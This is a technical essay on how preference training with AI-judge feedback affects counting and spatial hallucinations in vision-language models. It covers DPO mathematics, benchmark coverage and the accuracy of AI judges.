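# Counting and spatial errors in vision-language models after preference training with AI feedback

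## Object, counting and spatial errors, and how models are trained on AI preferences

A vision-language model, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL or GPT-4V, takes an image and some text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs or answer questions about them. The answers sometimes include statements that contradict the image, which researchers call hallucinations. Since 2023, preference training has been a common remedy. Someone marks the better of two answers to the same question about the same image, and training then makes answers like the better one more likely. Human comparison is slow and expensive, so developers have handed much of it to other models, and sometimes to the model being trained. These models' preferences are called AI feedback. The model that compares the answers is the judge, and the model that learns from the comparisons is the student.

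Most of the published gains are in reducing one kind of hallucination, mentioning an object that is not in the picture. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) already described hallucination of common objects as mostly eliminated. Published scores often cannot show whether the training also corrects wrong numbers and positions, because several of the standard tests do not measure those errors.

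### Three kinds of error

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with three apples on it and a mug to the left of the apples. "A knife lies next to the apples" is an object hallucination, because there is no knife. "Four apples lie on the table" is a counting error, because the apples are there but the number is wrong. "The mug stands to the right of the apples" is a spatial error, because both objects are in the picture but not in that arrangement.

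These error types overlap more than the example suggests. "Four apples" does, in a sense, add an apple that is not there, but by convention it is a counting error because the picture contains apples. The annotation rules of *ZINA* (2025) apply to single words. If a caption puts an apple on a table and the apple is somewhere else, the annotator clicks "on" and labels it a spatial error. Wrong quantities have their own label. Some errors are still hard to label under this rule. For example, "A second mug stands behind the apples" invents a mug, miscounts the mugs and gives a position.

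Research groups also classify these errors differently. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) counts quantity as an attribute, like colour and material, and groups position errors with other relationship errors. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats counting errors and invented objects as detection failures, and errors in relative position as localisation failures. A reported fall in "attribute errors" may or may not include better counting, so readers have to check each paper's definition.

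### How common wrong numbers and positions are

The clearest early figures come from *RLHF-V*, in which Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected answers to about 1,400 prompts from a model named Muffin and asked annotators to rewrite every wrong segment. The annotators changed an average of 2.65 segments per answer, in answers of about 64 words. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0%, actions 5.3% and miscellaneous errors 6.8%. That is roughly one correction to an object and one to a position or number per answer.

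These figures are shares of errors, not error rates. A description names many objects but states few numbers, so any particular number could have a rather high chance of being wrong even though only a sixth of the corrections involve numbers. The error rates cannot be calculated from the shares alone because the shares leave out correct statements.

The mix of errors also depends on the questions asked. In MHumanEval, a second test by Yu and colleagues, annotators mark errors by type in 146 answers. Before any preference training, Muffin gave a wrong number in 26.0% of these answers and a wrong position in 16.4%, the reverse of the order in the corrections. This may be because 96 of the 146 samples come from a set dominated by short questions, whose answers mention fewer positions than a full description does.

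Newer models make fewer errors. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked about 104,000 sentences, with separate labels for number, location, direction and relation. GPT-5 hallucinated in 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.6% for the older ShareGPT captioner. The errors in the collection often concern visual details or relations between objects and are easy to overlook. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) found that recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, had almost stopped inventing objects in descriptions of 200 images. But those descriptions were one sentence long, and the prompt told the models to leave out objects that did not help to explain the scene. The study also has no category for wrong counts or wrong positions, since its "spatial dependence error" measures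 whether a model relies on the same regions of an image as people do.

### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the training method in most of this work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, outlined it for text models in two steps. First sample two answers to each prompt and have people mark the better one; then minimise a loss function on the resulting pairs. AI feedback changes only who does the marking. (An older route runs through a separate reward model. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained one on 10,000 human comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise the student's reward.)

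Yu and colleagues give one of the more explicit recipes for the marking in *RLAIF-V*. The student answers the same prompt several times with the same settings but different random seeds. Because the answers come from one model, they share a style, so good and bad answers are more likely to differ in content than in wording. A language model then splits each answer into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and drops opinions. Each claim becomes a yes/no question. For example, "The mug stands to the right of the apples" becomes "Does the mug stand to the right of the apples?" The judge receives the image and the question and outputs probabilities for "yes" and "no". If "no" is more probable, the claim counts as rejected.

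Each answer starts with a score of zero and loses one point for every rejected claim. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores can form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer and the other as the rejected answer. The recipe keeps at most two random pairs per prompt. It also discards pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differ by less than a word, because the student might otherwise learn to write less. After a round of DPO, the recipe samples new answers from the updated student, because the old pairs contain answers that it no longer tends to give.

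This score weights all claims equally. Suppose one sampled answer puts the mug on the wrong side and another mentions a knife that isn't in the image, and both are otherwise right. If the judge rejects both wrong claims, each answer scores −1 and they don't form a preference pair. If the judge rejects the knife but accepts the misplaced mug, the mug answer scores 0 and the knife answer −1, so the mug answer enters the training data as the chosen one.

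The judge does not have to be stronger than the model it judges. In one of the two settings in *RLAIF-V*, the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT judges answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. In the other, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM judges its own answers.

The coverage of the checks matters as well as who performs them. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,200 samples, which are based on checks of 19,610 objects, 2,562 attributes and 897 relationships. About 85% of the checks were therefore on objects and 4% on relationships, although relationships were the hardest category for the models. The human corrections in *RLHF-V* had a different balance. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since the newer paper's count things checked and *RLHF-V*'s count errors found, but the newer data give a student model far more evidence about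 objects than about the relationships between them.

### The DPO loss

The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived depends on how much training has changed the probability of each answer. Call the factor of change $\rho$:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

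with the following notation:

- $x$ is the input, here the image together with the question.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one ("w" for win, "l" for lose).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives answer $y$ to input $x$. Training changes the student's parameters $\theta$.
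- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the student from before training.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the student to the reference model.

The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximize the reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Under a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The $\beta\log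 Z(x)$ terms cancel in the difference, leaving the expression inside the loss. The student therefore serves as its own reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the reference model implicitly limits the student's drift.

A smaller $\beta$ lets training move the student much further from the reference model. At the start the two are identical, so $\rho$ is 1 for both answers and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. In an invented example, training makes the chosen answer 1.5 times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected answer half as probable, which shifts the ratio between them by a factor of 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in *RLHF-V*, the loss on this pair is then about 0.46. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is still 0.64, and the ratio would have to shift by a factor of 243 to bring it down to 0.46. Updates give the most weight to pairs that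 the student still ranks the wrong way round, relative to the reference model, and little weight to pairs that it already separates well.

The loss has no term for objects, numbers or positions. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and plain DPO treats all tokens alike. If two answers are identical until one has "three" and the other "four", the shared opening cancels, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of the number and the tokens after it. If the answers differ in twenty places, a single preference label applies to all twenty. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues tried to focus training on the corrected parts of an answer. They paired each answer with a corrected version, and their variant of DPO gives tokens in the corrected segments five times the weight of the rest.

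### What the benchmarks register

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

A program searches the caption for words that match one of 80 object types from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and compares them with the types listed in the image's labels and human captions. It reduces "four apples" to "apple", so the caption passes if the image contains any number of apples. Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions. In Yu and colleagues' version, the model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight different prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the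 objects from each description. ChatGPT is instructed to give object names without attributes, so numbers are dropped before scoring.

Both measures depend on how much a model writes. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared a prompt for "a short caption" with one for "a brief description". Under the second prompt, the average length of LLaVA's captions rose from 64 to 91, and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A student model that learns to write less can therefore score better without perceiving images any better.

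Li and colleagues proposed POPE to avoid this problem. It asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The absent objects are random, frequent, or often found with objects that are in the image. Length no longer matters, but POPE tests only presence, and Li and colleagues explicitly left number and position to later work. POPE also inherits COCO's labelling mistakes. When *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the images, the ranking of models shifted notably.

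The AMBER benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has two parts. In the first, the model describes 1,004 images and a program checks the nouns, so this part covers only objects. It also reports coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions, which exposes a model that improves its accuracy by mentioning fewer objects. The second part has 4,924 yes/no questions about existence, 7,628 about attributes, including number, and 1,664 about relations. The relation questions test only whether two objects are in direct contact, so a model could confuse left and right in every image without lowering its score.

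A yes/no question about a number is also an easier test than a request to count. LLaVA 1.5 got 75.4% of AMBER's number questions right. An older model, mPLUG-Owl, got 50.5%, but it caught only 1.2% of the false numbers, so it answered "yes" to practically everything. Many papers publish one accuracy figure or one F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for all 14,216 questions, which makes a change in counting hard to see. MME-Hall, described in *Generate, but Verify* (2025), also consists mostly of yes/no questions but has separate dimensions for existence, counting, position and colour.

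Sun and colleagues designed MMHal-Bench, which includes open-ended questions about counting and spatial relations. These are two of its eight question types, each with 12 questions, so a single answer changes the score for a type by more than eight percentage points. If a model's true error rate on a type is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 14 points. Sun and colleagues also picked questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated, so improvements over that model look larger than they would on a neutral set.

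GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the image, using a list of object categories and a human-written reference answer. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with people in 94% of cases in one comparison. But Yu and colleagues in *RLHF-V* found it unreliable at detecting hallucinations because the reference texts are incomplete, so they used human graders for that part. Short or evasive answers can also earn high marks, as the designers warn.

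For the kitchen photograph, the tests would register the three wrong sentences as follows.

| Test | Invented knife | Four apples instead of three | Mug on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, Object HalBench | yes | no | no |
| POPE | if a question names a knife | no | no |
| AMBER, descriptions | yes | no | no |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | if a question names a knife | if a question gives the number | no |
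| MMHal-Bench | yes | yes, mainly in 12 questions | yes, mainly in 12 questions |
| MHumanEval | yes | yes | yes |

MHumanEval does best here because people read the answers and label each error by type. This is expensive. When Yu and colleagues reused the test in *RLAIF-V*, they recorded only whether an answer contained any hallucination, which costs less but doesn't show which types of error occurred.

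### Persistence, entrenchment and a rising share

Even when errors are sorted by type, a change can be misread, because one type's share of the errors can rise while its count stays the same. Suppose a student makes 100 errors on a test before training: 60 invented objects, 20 wrong counts and 20 wrong positions. If training removes 80% of the object errors and leaves the others alone, 52 errors remain, and the share that are wrong counts rises from 20% to 38%. A chart of error types would make counting look like a growing problem, but the 20 counting errors have merely persisted, and their share rose only because object errors fell.

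Entrenchment is a stronger claim. It means that an error type becomes more frequent after training, or that the student gives the wrong answer with higher probability. In the same invented case, an increase in wrong counts from 20 to 26 would be entrenchment.

| | Before training | Counts persist | Counts become entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented objects | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong counts | 20 | 20 | 26 |
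| Wrong positions | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All errors | 100 | 52 | 58 |
| Share of wrong counts | 20% | 38% | 45% |

The total falls by 42% even in the last column. A paper that published only the total would correctly report a large improvement but would not show that counting had got worse.

Training can entrench an error, in the sense of making it more probable, without changing the error count. Suppose the student gives the wrong answer, "four", a probability of 55% and "three" 45% before training, and 90% and 10% afterwards. A test that always takes the most probable answer records one counting error both times. To detect the change, a researcher has to read the probabilities or sample answers to the same question repeatedly.

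A fall in counting errors can also be misleading, because a model can make fewer errors by stating fewer numbers. Suppose a student model states 40 numbers before training and gets 20 wrong, then states 20 afterwards and gets 10 wrong. Its errors have halved, but it is still wrong half the time. Errors per answer, the usual measure, can't distinguish this from real progress. Errors per stated number can, as can a test where every question requires a number.

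## How errors that the judge misses affect the training signal

If a judge rejects an answer that invents a knife but accepts one that puts a mug in the wrong place, the second answer can enter the training data as the chosen one. How much this matters depends on how often judges accept wrong numbers and positions. Researchers have studied this by planting errors in good answers and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. The DPO loss determines how the resulting labels affect the student model.

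### How often judges miss planted errors

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, built a benchmark called FOCUS for this purpose. For the part on text answers, they picked 600 prompts with images from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each prompt, and people reviewed the answers. The same model then rewrote them with one type of error at a time, under instructions to keep the text plausible. In one example, a cardboard tiger stands in front of cereal boxes, and the altered answer puts it behind them. Annotators compared each altered answer with the original and separated real errors from harmless changes such as paraphrases. The final set has 1,253 answers with a real error and 473 with a harmless change.

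The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all strong models of early 2026. When a judge scored one answer at a time, an error counted as missed if the altered answer got the same score as the original. When it compared the two answers, anything except a clear choice of the original counted as a miss, including a tie. When it scored the altered answer with the original as a reference, a perfect score counted as a miss. The ranges below cover all four judges and, except in the reference setting, four prompts.

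| Judge's task | Real errors missed | Harmless changes treated as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | 24.6–47.6% | 25.8–50.0% |
| Score one answer against a reference | 15.1–21.8% | 17.3–26.1% |
| Compare two answers | 11.6–22.8% | 12.0–22.5% |

Comparing two answers therefore works better than scoring one, probably because the judge can see which detail to check when two nearly identical texts are side by side. The advantage may be smaller in real training data, since two answers sampled from a student usually differ in many places. The last column shows a drawback of comparison. When the two answers were equally good, the judges still preferred one of them in roughly four out of five cases or more. In a training set, those verdicts would become preference pairs from which the student would learn nothing about the image.

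The prompt also affects how many errors a judge misses. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 41.6% of errors when it gave a single score under a plain prompt, and 24.6% when it had to score aspects such as trustworthiness and visual grounding separately. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

FOCUS reports less about how error types differ. Khan and colleagues chart miss rates for four broad categories, which do not match the division into objects, counts and positions.

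| Planted error | Altered answers | Category | What else the category contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | 90 | Visual grounding (500 answers) | Wrong objects, wrong attributes, lost detail |
| Invented object or detail | 83 | Visual grounding (500 answers) | The same |
| Wrong number | 86 | Visual reasoning (388 answers) | Misread charts, wrong causes, steps in the wrong order |

The visual grounding category includes both invented objects and wrong positions, so its average does not show which of them judges catch more easily. "Wrong number" is also broader than a miscount, since it includes percentages, measurements and dates. Visual grounding was one of the two hardest categories when judges scored answers one at a time, but they missed substantially fewer of its errors when they compared answers. Because the category's average combines spatial errors with five other kinds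 of edit, it is weak evidence for Khan and colleagues' claim that spatial errors are a particular weakness of the judges.

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, includes smaller judges, closer in size to those in many training experiments. It uses questions about video clips of the kind that blind and low-vision people might ask an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one or two of twelve types of failure into reference answers. Two researchers checked 200 of the results and found the intended failure in 94.8% and an unintended one in 6.8%. Wrong positions are a separate type, but wrong quantities are grouped with invented objects, wrong categories and wrong physical states. For the two strongest judges, the consistently hard types were omitted evidence, internal contradictions and failure to ask for clarification, so neither wrong positions nor the group that includes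 wrong quantities stood out as the worst.

The judges performed poorly overall. When asked to name up to two failure types in an answer with one planted failure, GPT-5.4 included the right type in 52.6% of cases, and the best of five open models did so in 24.6%. Choosing two of the twelve types at random would succeed in 16.7%. Zhao and colleagues also had judges compare the reference answer with the altered one, in both orders. GPT-5.4 chose the reference both times in 65.4% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.2%, and the open models in 22.7% to 34.9%. Choosing at random each time would give 25%.

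One of the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose whichever answer came second in 50.5% of cases. If a developer shuffles the order, its choices in those cases are random. If a tie counts as half a success, the probability $q$ that the judge prefers the correct answer is roughly between 0.54 and 0.69 for Qwen3-VL-8B and between 0.72 and 0.88 for GPT-5.4, depending on how the remaining fifth of the cases divides between ties and wrong choices. These estimates pool errors of perception, reasoning and advice, so accuracy on spatial positions alone could be higher or lower.

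Training did little to improve the small judge. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 of their examples, which raised its diagnostic accuracy on the largest of the three datasets from 23.65% to 23.90%. A further round of DPO lowered it to 23.46%. Giving the judge the output of object detectors and depth estimators, and a fixed sequence of checks, helped more, adding 3.2 to 6.4 points.

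### When the judge favours the wrong answer

A missed error does not always produce a wrong label. If the judge scores answers separately and misses the only difference between them, they tie, and the developer can discard the pair. If the judge guesses instead, half of the missed errors still get the right label. At the FOCUS miss rates for pairwise comparison, guessing would give a $q$ of 0.89 to 0.94. Even if the judge chose the wrong answer every time it missed an error, $q$ would be at least 0.77. For $q$ to fall below 0.5, some feature of the wrong answer has to make the judge prefer it.

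Judges also seem to favor more detailed answers. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, compared the verdicts of several judges with human preferences. They had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning it offered more explanation, context or examples. On one of their benchmarks, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 59.0 points lower on pairs where people had preferred the less informative answer than on the rest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 40.6 points lower. Removing the image only slightly reduced GPT-4o's agreement with people, from 66.5% to 65.5% of cases.

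These pairs made up 32% of that benchmark, so the overall scores imply that GPT-4o judged roughly 26% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly 39%, and LLaVA-1.6-34B (also known as LLaVA-NeXT) about 18%. This last model is the judge in one of the two settings of *RLAIF-V*, but there it answers yes/no questions about single claims and never compares whole answers. Answer length explains part of the problem, but GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points when Zou and colleagues equalised the lengths. The judges often answered the question correctly when asked it directly, so poor vision alone does not explain the problem.

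A judge biased toward specific answers will tend to choose "four apples" over "some apples" even if the number is wrong. If the choice is between "four apples" and "three apples", both are equally specific and the bias favors neither. The bias should therefore do the most harm when one answer gives a number or position and the other is vague. This is an inference, because Zou and colleagues did not sort their results by error type.

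Judges can also fail on the same pairs. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran four small judges on preference pairs from five existing datasets, including *RLHF-V* and *RLAIF-V*, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Many of these turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled, but 932 remained after human checks. A vote among the four judges would have mislabelled every one of them. A much larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, chose the better answer in only 32.8% of the benchmark's hallucination pairs. Because the pairs were selected for the judges' errors, these figures don't show how common such pairs are.

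Judges can also favour invented objects, so their reliability doesn't divide neatly between objects and everything else. Of the 895 pairs with an error label, 531 involved the existence of objects and 60 involved counts, while positions were part of a mixed "recognition" type.

### What DPO learns from an unreliable judge

Take two answers that are identical except for one detail, say "three apples" and "four apples" when there are three. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one. In the notation of the DPO loss, $h = \ln\frac{\rho(\text{correct})}{\rho(\text{wrong})}$, and before training $h = 0$. A share $q$ of the labels marks the correct answer as chosen, and the remaining share $1-q$ marks the wrong one. The average loss is then

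$$L(h) = -q\,\ln\sigma(\beta h) - (1-q)\,\ln\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Its slope is $L'(h) = \beta\,(\sigma(\beta h) - q)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta h) = q$. Solving for $h$ gives

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The loss is convex in $h$, so this is its only minimum. If $p_0$ is the probability before training that the student gives the correct answer rather than the wrong one, and $p^*$ the probability at the minimum, then

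$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $q = 0.5$ the last factor is 1 and the student's odds of being right don't change. The student moves towards the correct answer when $q$ is above 0.5 and towards the wrong one when it is below. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $q/(1-q)$ raised to the tenth power. If the student starts out right 70% of the time (odds of 2.33) and $q$ is 0.4, the factor is $(0.4/0.6)^{10} \approx 0.017$, the new odds are about 0.04, and the student ends up right about 4% of the time.

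| Judge accuracy $q$ | Student right at the optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | Student right at the optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4% | 51% |
| 0.45 | 24% | 61% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.55 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.60 | 99% | 84% |

In the table, a judge that is wrong 40% of the time would still produce a student that is right 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, because DPO amplifies a small majority in the labels. DPO amplifies a small majority for the wrong answer equally, and a larger $\beta$ weakens this amplification in both cases.

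These values are the limit for a model that can set this probability freely and trains until the loss stops falling. They also assume many labels for the same kind of pair. With a single label the loss has no minimum, since it keeps falling as the student moves towards the answer the label favours. In practice $q$ is best read as an average over many pairs that the student treats alike, such as photographs with three or four of something. Real runs stop long before the limit, because they typically make only a few passes over the data with a small learning rate, and the optimum at $q = 0.4$ would require the odds to change by a factor of 58.

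For a short run, the slope at the start is more informative. At $h = 0$ it equals $\beta(0.5 - q)$, so the initial push towards the correct answer is proportional to $q - 0.5$. Suppose a judge's accuracy $q$ is 0.9 on invented objects and 0.55 on positions. Pairs that differ in an object then push the student eight times as hard, on average, as pairs that differ in a position. The gap widens if the data also contain more pairs about objects. Object hallucinations could fall a long way while spatial errors hardly change, even though the judge prefers the correct position more often than not. I expect this kind of persistence to be more common than entrenchment, which needs a $q$ below 0.5.

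### Wrong counts inside chosen answers

The answers discussed so far differed in one detail, but sampled answers usually differ in several. A wrong count can then end up in the chosen answer even if the judge makes no mistake.

Suppose a model gives two answers about the kitchen photograph, which shows three apples and no cutlery. The first is "Four apples lie on the table, with a mug to their left." The second is "Three apples lie on the table, with a mug to their left and a knife and a spoon in front." A judge that checks every claim correctly finds one error in the first answer and two in the second, so it chooses the first. The label is right by the judge's rule, but the chosen answer has the wrong number of apples.

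The gradient of the loss shows why the student learns the count as well. For one pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\left[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

where $h$ is now the log-ratio between the chosen and the rejected answer. The factor in front applies equally to every token of an answer. In the example both answers open with the number. The update raises the probability of "Four" at that point and lowers that of "Three". At the start of training the factor is $\beta/2$, exactly as it would be for a pair that differed only in the number and carried the wrong label. The chosen answer won because it has no knife and no spoon, but the loss contains no record of the reason.

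The damage may be limited in a longer run. The factor shrinks as the student learns to separate the two answers, which it can do by making the cutlery less likely. After that, the pair has little further effect on the number.

For counting, the relevant $q$ is the probability that the judge chooses the answer with the right count, whether or not it does so because of the count. If the judge ignores numbers, and wrong counts are equally common in the answers it prefers and those it rejects, this probability is 0.5. Some pairs will then reinforce wrong counts and others will correct them, and on average these effects cancel.

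### How counts can improve without a judge that counts

The cancellation fails if errors occur together. Some sampled answers may follow the image more closely than others in every respect, and a judge that selects answers without invented objects will then also select better counts. An invented example shows how large this spillover could be. Suppose half of a student's answers to a prompt are careful and half careless, with these error rates:

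| | Invents an object | Gives a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answers | 10% | 20% |
| Careless answers | 50% | 60% |

The judge checks answers only for invented objects, and in each pair it prefers an answer without one to an answer with one. The count is wrong in 34% of the chosen answers and 53% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair has the right count, it is the chosen answer 69% of the time, so $q$ for counting is 0.69 even though the judge cannot count. The other 31% of these pairs reinforce a wrong count, but they are the minority, so finding such pairs in a dataset does not prove that training on it makes counting worse.

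The correlation could also be reversed, with answers that invent fewer objects miscounting more often. An answer that lists the apples one by one might count them better, but it is longer and has more chances to mention something that is not there. If we swap the two rates of wrong counts in the example, $q$ falls to about 0.30, and the same judge, with the same accuracy on objects, would push the student towards wrong counts.

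To test directly whether answers with invented objects also contain more wrong counts, researchers could sample many answers per image and compare those that invent objects with those that do not. The correlation has to hold among answers to the same image because those are the answers DPO compares. Evidence that crowded photographs produce more errors of both kinds would therefore not settle the question. Benchmarks with planted errors cannot settle it either, because the experimenters decide which errors occur together.

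Spillover also requires the two answers in a pair to give different counts. If the student gives the right count 70% of the time and the same wrong count otherwise, two sampled answers give different counts 42% of the time. If it is right only 5% of the time, they differ 9.5% of the time. When both answers contain "four" after the same opening words, the number cancels out of the loss, so the pair does not train the student to change it. Even with a perfect judge, preference pairs drawn from the student's own answers are therefore slowest to correct the counts it almost always gets wrong.

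## LLaVA-RLHF and FGAIF: scores by question type under human and AI feedback

LLaVA-RLHF and FGAIF are two early experiments that reported scores by question type for models trained on preferences. LLaVA-RLHF, by Sun and colleagues, used human preferences, so it serves as the comparison case. FGAIF, which followed in 2024, used feedback from AI models instead, and its scores suggest that answers about spatial relations can improve with this training. Neither experiment settles what happens to counting, partly because both used MMHal-Bench, which has only 12 questions of each type.

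### The reward model in LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues first trained a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), using 98,000 LLaVA conversations and about 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets. This is the "before" model in their comparison. Crowdworkers judged 10,000 pairs of its answers, choosing the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if neither had any, the more helpful one.

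The reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA but outputs a single number for a whole answer. It learns to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one. The student then generates new answers, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm updates it in steps of limited size, making answers more likely when their reward is higher than expected.

In early runs, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the student's answers. It had started as a copy of the supervised model, so it was also weak at interpreting images. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it text about the image as well, both when training it on the preferences and when using it to score the student. The text was five human-written captions for a COCO photograph, or three written explanations of the correct answer for a question from the A-OKVQA dataset. They also rewarded correct answers to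 questions with a known answer, and penalised longer answers in most cases.

The captions helped. The student scored 1.8 on MMHal-Bench with an ordinary reward model of the same size, no better than before preference training, and 2.1 with the added facts and rewards. But captions probably help more with objects than with numbers or positions. If all five captions of the kitchen photograph mention "apples and a mug on a table", an invented knife looks suspicious, but a fourth apple or a mug on the wrong side doesn't contradict them.

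The human labels may also have been weak on these details. One of the three worked examples for crowdworkers depends on whether a cat's front paws are under its chest or in front of it. Sun and colleagues explain that the first answer gets this wrong and the second is accurate, yet they label the first as having fewer hallucinations. In another example, one answer gives a count of "at least 13 people" in a street, and the explanation covers a shop, some vehicles and an umbrella but not the number.

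### Scores before and after preference training

GPT-4 grades each MMHal-Bench answer from 0 to 6. Answers with a hallucination get 0, 1 or 2, depending on how informative they are, and answers without one get 3 to 6. The table gives Sun and colleagues' average scores for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Question type | 7B, supervised | 7B, after preference training | 13B, supervised | 13B, after preference training |
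|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 2.75 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.33 |
| Absent objects | 2.08 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 2.67 |
| Comparison | 1.42 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Counting | 1.83 | 1.92 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| Spatial relations | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| Environment | 2.17 | 2.25 | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| Whole-image description | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Other | 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.75 | 2.42 |
| All 96 questions | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
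| Answers with a hallucination | 67% | 68% | 55% | 57% |

In the 13B columns, reducing one type of error appears to have increased another. Scores on questions about absent objects (for example, whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, when there is no jam) rose by 0.92 points, while counting scores fell by one point. Spatial relation scores barely changed.

This pattern doesn't hold for the 7B model. Its score on absent objects fell by 0.25, while its scores on counting and relations each rose by less than 0.1.

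The bottom row also shows that the averages don't measure accuracy alone. Preference training raised the overall score at both sizes, but the number of answers containing a hallucination also rose slightly, from about 64 to 65 at 7B and from 53 to 55 at 13B. The higher averages must therefore come from answers that GPT-4 rated as more informative.

### What 12 questions can show

With 12 questions per category, the 13B model's fall in average counting score from 3.25 to 2.25 is a loss of 12 points, from 39 to 27. Two answers dropping from 6 to 0 would account for this, as would three dropping from 5 to 1 or four dropping from 4 to 1. The gain on absent objects is 11 points. The change in spatial relations is one point, which one slightly more informative answer could produce.

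For a rough estimate of the noise, suppose a model answers half the counting questions correctly, and GPT-4 gives 5 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2, and the average over 12 questions has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.58$. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.82 if their scores are independent, or about 0.58 if the scores have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible because both models answer the same questions. A fall of one point is therefore between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors. The table contains 16 before-and-after comparisons, so one or two changes of this size would not be surprising even if training had no effect on any question type.

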